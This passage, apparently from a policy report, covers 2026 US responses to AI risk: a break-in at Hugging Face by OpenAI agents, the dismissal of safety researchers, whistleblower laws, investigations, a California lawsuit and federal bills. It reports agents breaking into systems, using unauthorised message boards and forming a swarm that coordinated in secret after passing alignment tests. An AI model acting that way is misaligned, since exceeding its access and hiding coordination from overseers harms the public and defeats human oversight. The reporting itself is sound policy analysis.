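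But the break-in had not made AI catastrophe a leading subject in Washington. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that until the weekend of 12 September, much of the debate there was about data centres and the electricity they use. The employees' petition of 28 July did not cause a comparable stir either, although it had more than 1,000 signatures and came a week after OpenAI's admission. It made a cautious request, while Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

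The comparison is imperfect because Congress was about to leave for its August recess when the petition came out. Coxon's post also came just days after Reuters revealed, on 4 September, that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, and the weekend after his post, the heads of several large AI companies called for slower development. Any of these could account for part of the reaction.

The July break-in seems to have mattered most to members who already worked on AI and had bills to promote, while Coxon's resignation reached many who did not. Neither event persuaded the people who decided which bills would get a vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. Thune was more receptive and told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI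 guardrails*, "I do think that the threats are real". But his deputy, John Barrasso, doubted that any proposal was ready for a vote.

Unlike an explosion, the break-in became public only because someone disclosed it. OpenAI admitted what its agents had done only after Hugging Face had reported the attack. Reporters and outside investigators revealed later attacks, in one case after OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, or had decided to say nothing, Congress might have had no incident to discuss.

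### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the end of September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump called "morally binding". One commitment was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

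OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny it and say they believe all their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives their individual accounts. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of the company's own error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers and take the researchers' side.

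OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Disappearing messages would make it harder for OpenAI to prove what the researchers had shared, and for the researchers to prove that they had shared nothing confidential.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the Democrats asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. The word "apparent" was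 sensible because, if the researchers' account is right, they had not leaked anything and were not whistleblowers in the usual sense.

In the letter's most damaging passage, the members cited a *New York Times* report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings.

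This closely resembles the invented case of the sticking valve, except that the warnings became public only after the accident. If the two employees had gone to a reporter in the spring, they would have had a specific complaint about present conduct, but OpenAI could have replied that no agent had ever broken into anything.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms and Meta removed its rules on children, the clearest concessions companies made in response to disclosures. In both cases reporters had a document, and the company could drop the policy with little harm to its business.

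Slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice, and the companies took steps toward it mainly because of what their agents had done. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests over the summer while they added monitoring. OpenAI also began pushing for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, but Reuters linked the decision to the agents that had gone rogue and to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development.

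Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on its most capable models until someone independent could oversee them. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it had paused training and testing of those models from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause seems to have ended four weeks before the members wrote.

### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the main legal change that the employees' complaints of 2024 helped bring about. It also grew out of a broader AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had included whistleblower protection in the first and brought it back in SB 53.

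SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A test result suggesting that a model might kill 20 people would not meet that threshold. The law also covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

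SB 53 would probably have given Coxon little protection. He worked on pretraining rather than on safety incidents, and he spoke to the public, while the law protects reports to managers and government authorities. Its limit on who can receive reports would also be a problem for an employee who took a concern to an outside safety group, as OpenAI accuses its three researchers of doing.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception. New York's general whistleblower law, like Illinois's, also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, without California's threshold of 50 casualties.

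Grassley's federal bill would apply a similar standard to AI employees across the country. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues support the amendment. They note that earlier protections for financial whistleblowers came only after a disaster or a scandal such as Enron's collapse, and urge Congress not to wait for one in AI.

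They are also unsure whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July break-in and reported it to the government. Even a good law would leave some disputes unresolved, since an employer can always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

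### Investigations and a lawsuit

Hawley, who had investigated Meta in 2025, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In a letter to Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he mentioned "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", which may refer to Coxon, but his questions were about the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had known by May that its agents were using unauthorised message boards. He also wrote that in early July the company's leaders rebuilt a compromised server and let the tests restart without understanding what the agents were doing.

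Hawley's accusation is about what managers knew and when, so it resembles a scandal more than an accident report. The break-in gave him a reason to ask for the company's records, in which he found somebody to blame. As a subcommittee chairman, he also had more power to demand answers than Casar, whose party was in the minority in the House and could not issue subpoenas on its own.

On 5 October, New York City's council held a hearing of all 51 members on a package of AI bills. It subpoenaed two former insiders, Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, while Coxon volunteered to testify, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Coxon told the council that people at AI companies no longer check AI-written code very carefully. Kokotajlo supported his warning with the Hugging Face agents, a kind of example he did not have in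 2024. They had scored reasonably well on alignment tests, he said, "and yet they formed a swarm and coordinated in secret".

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit depends on an incident, but the employees' earlier warnings could help the state show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, much as company memos helped the states that sued tobacco companies.

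### Federal proposals in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, as the 1938 and 1962 laws do for drugs.
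- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models did to others without anyone intending it.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. As it stood in September, the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, which had cost it support among safety campaigners and some Democrats. Meanwhile, the states had continued to legislate. Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and two months before Coxon resigned, so neither event can have prompted the law.

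The December proposals are stricter than the bill Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, probably in part because of the events of the summer. But they seem unlikely to pass. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
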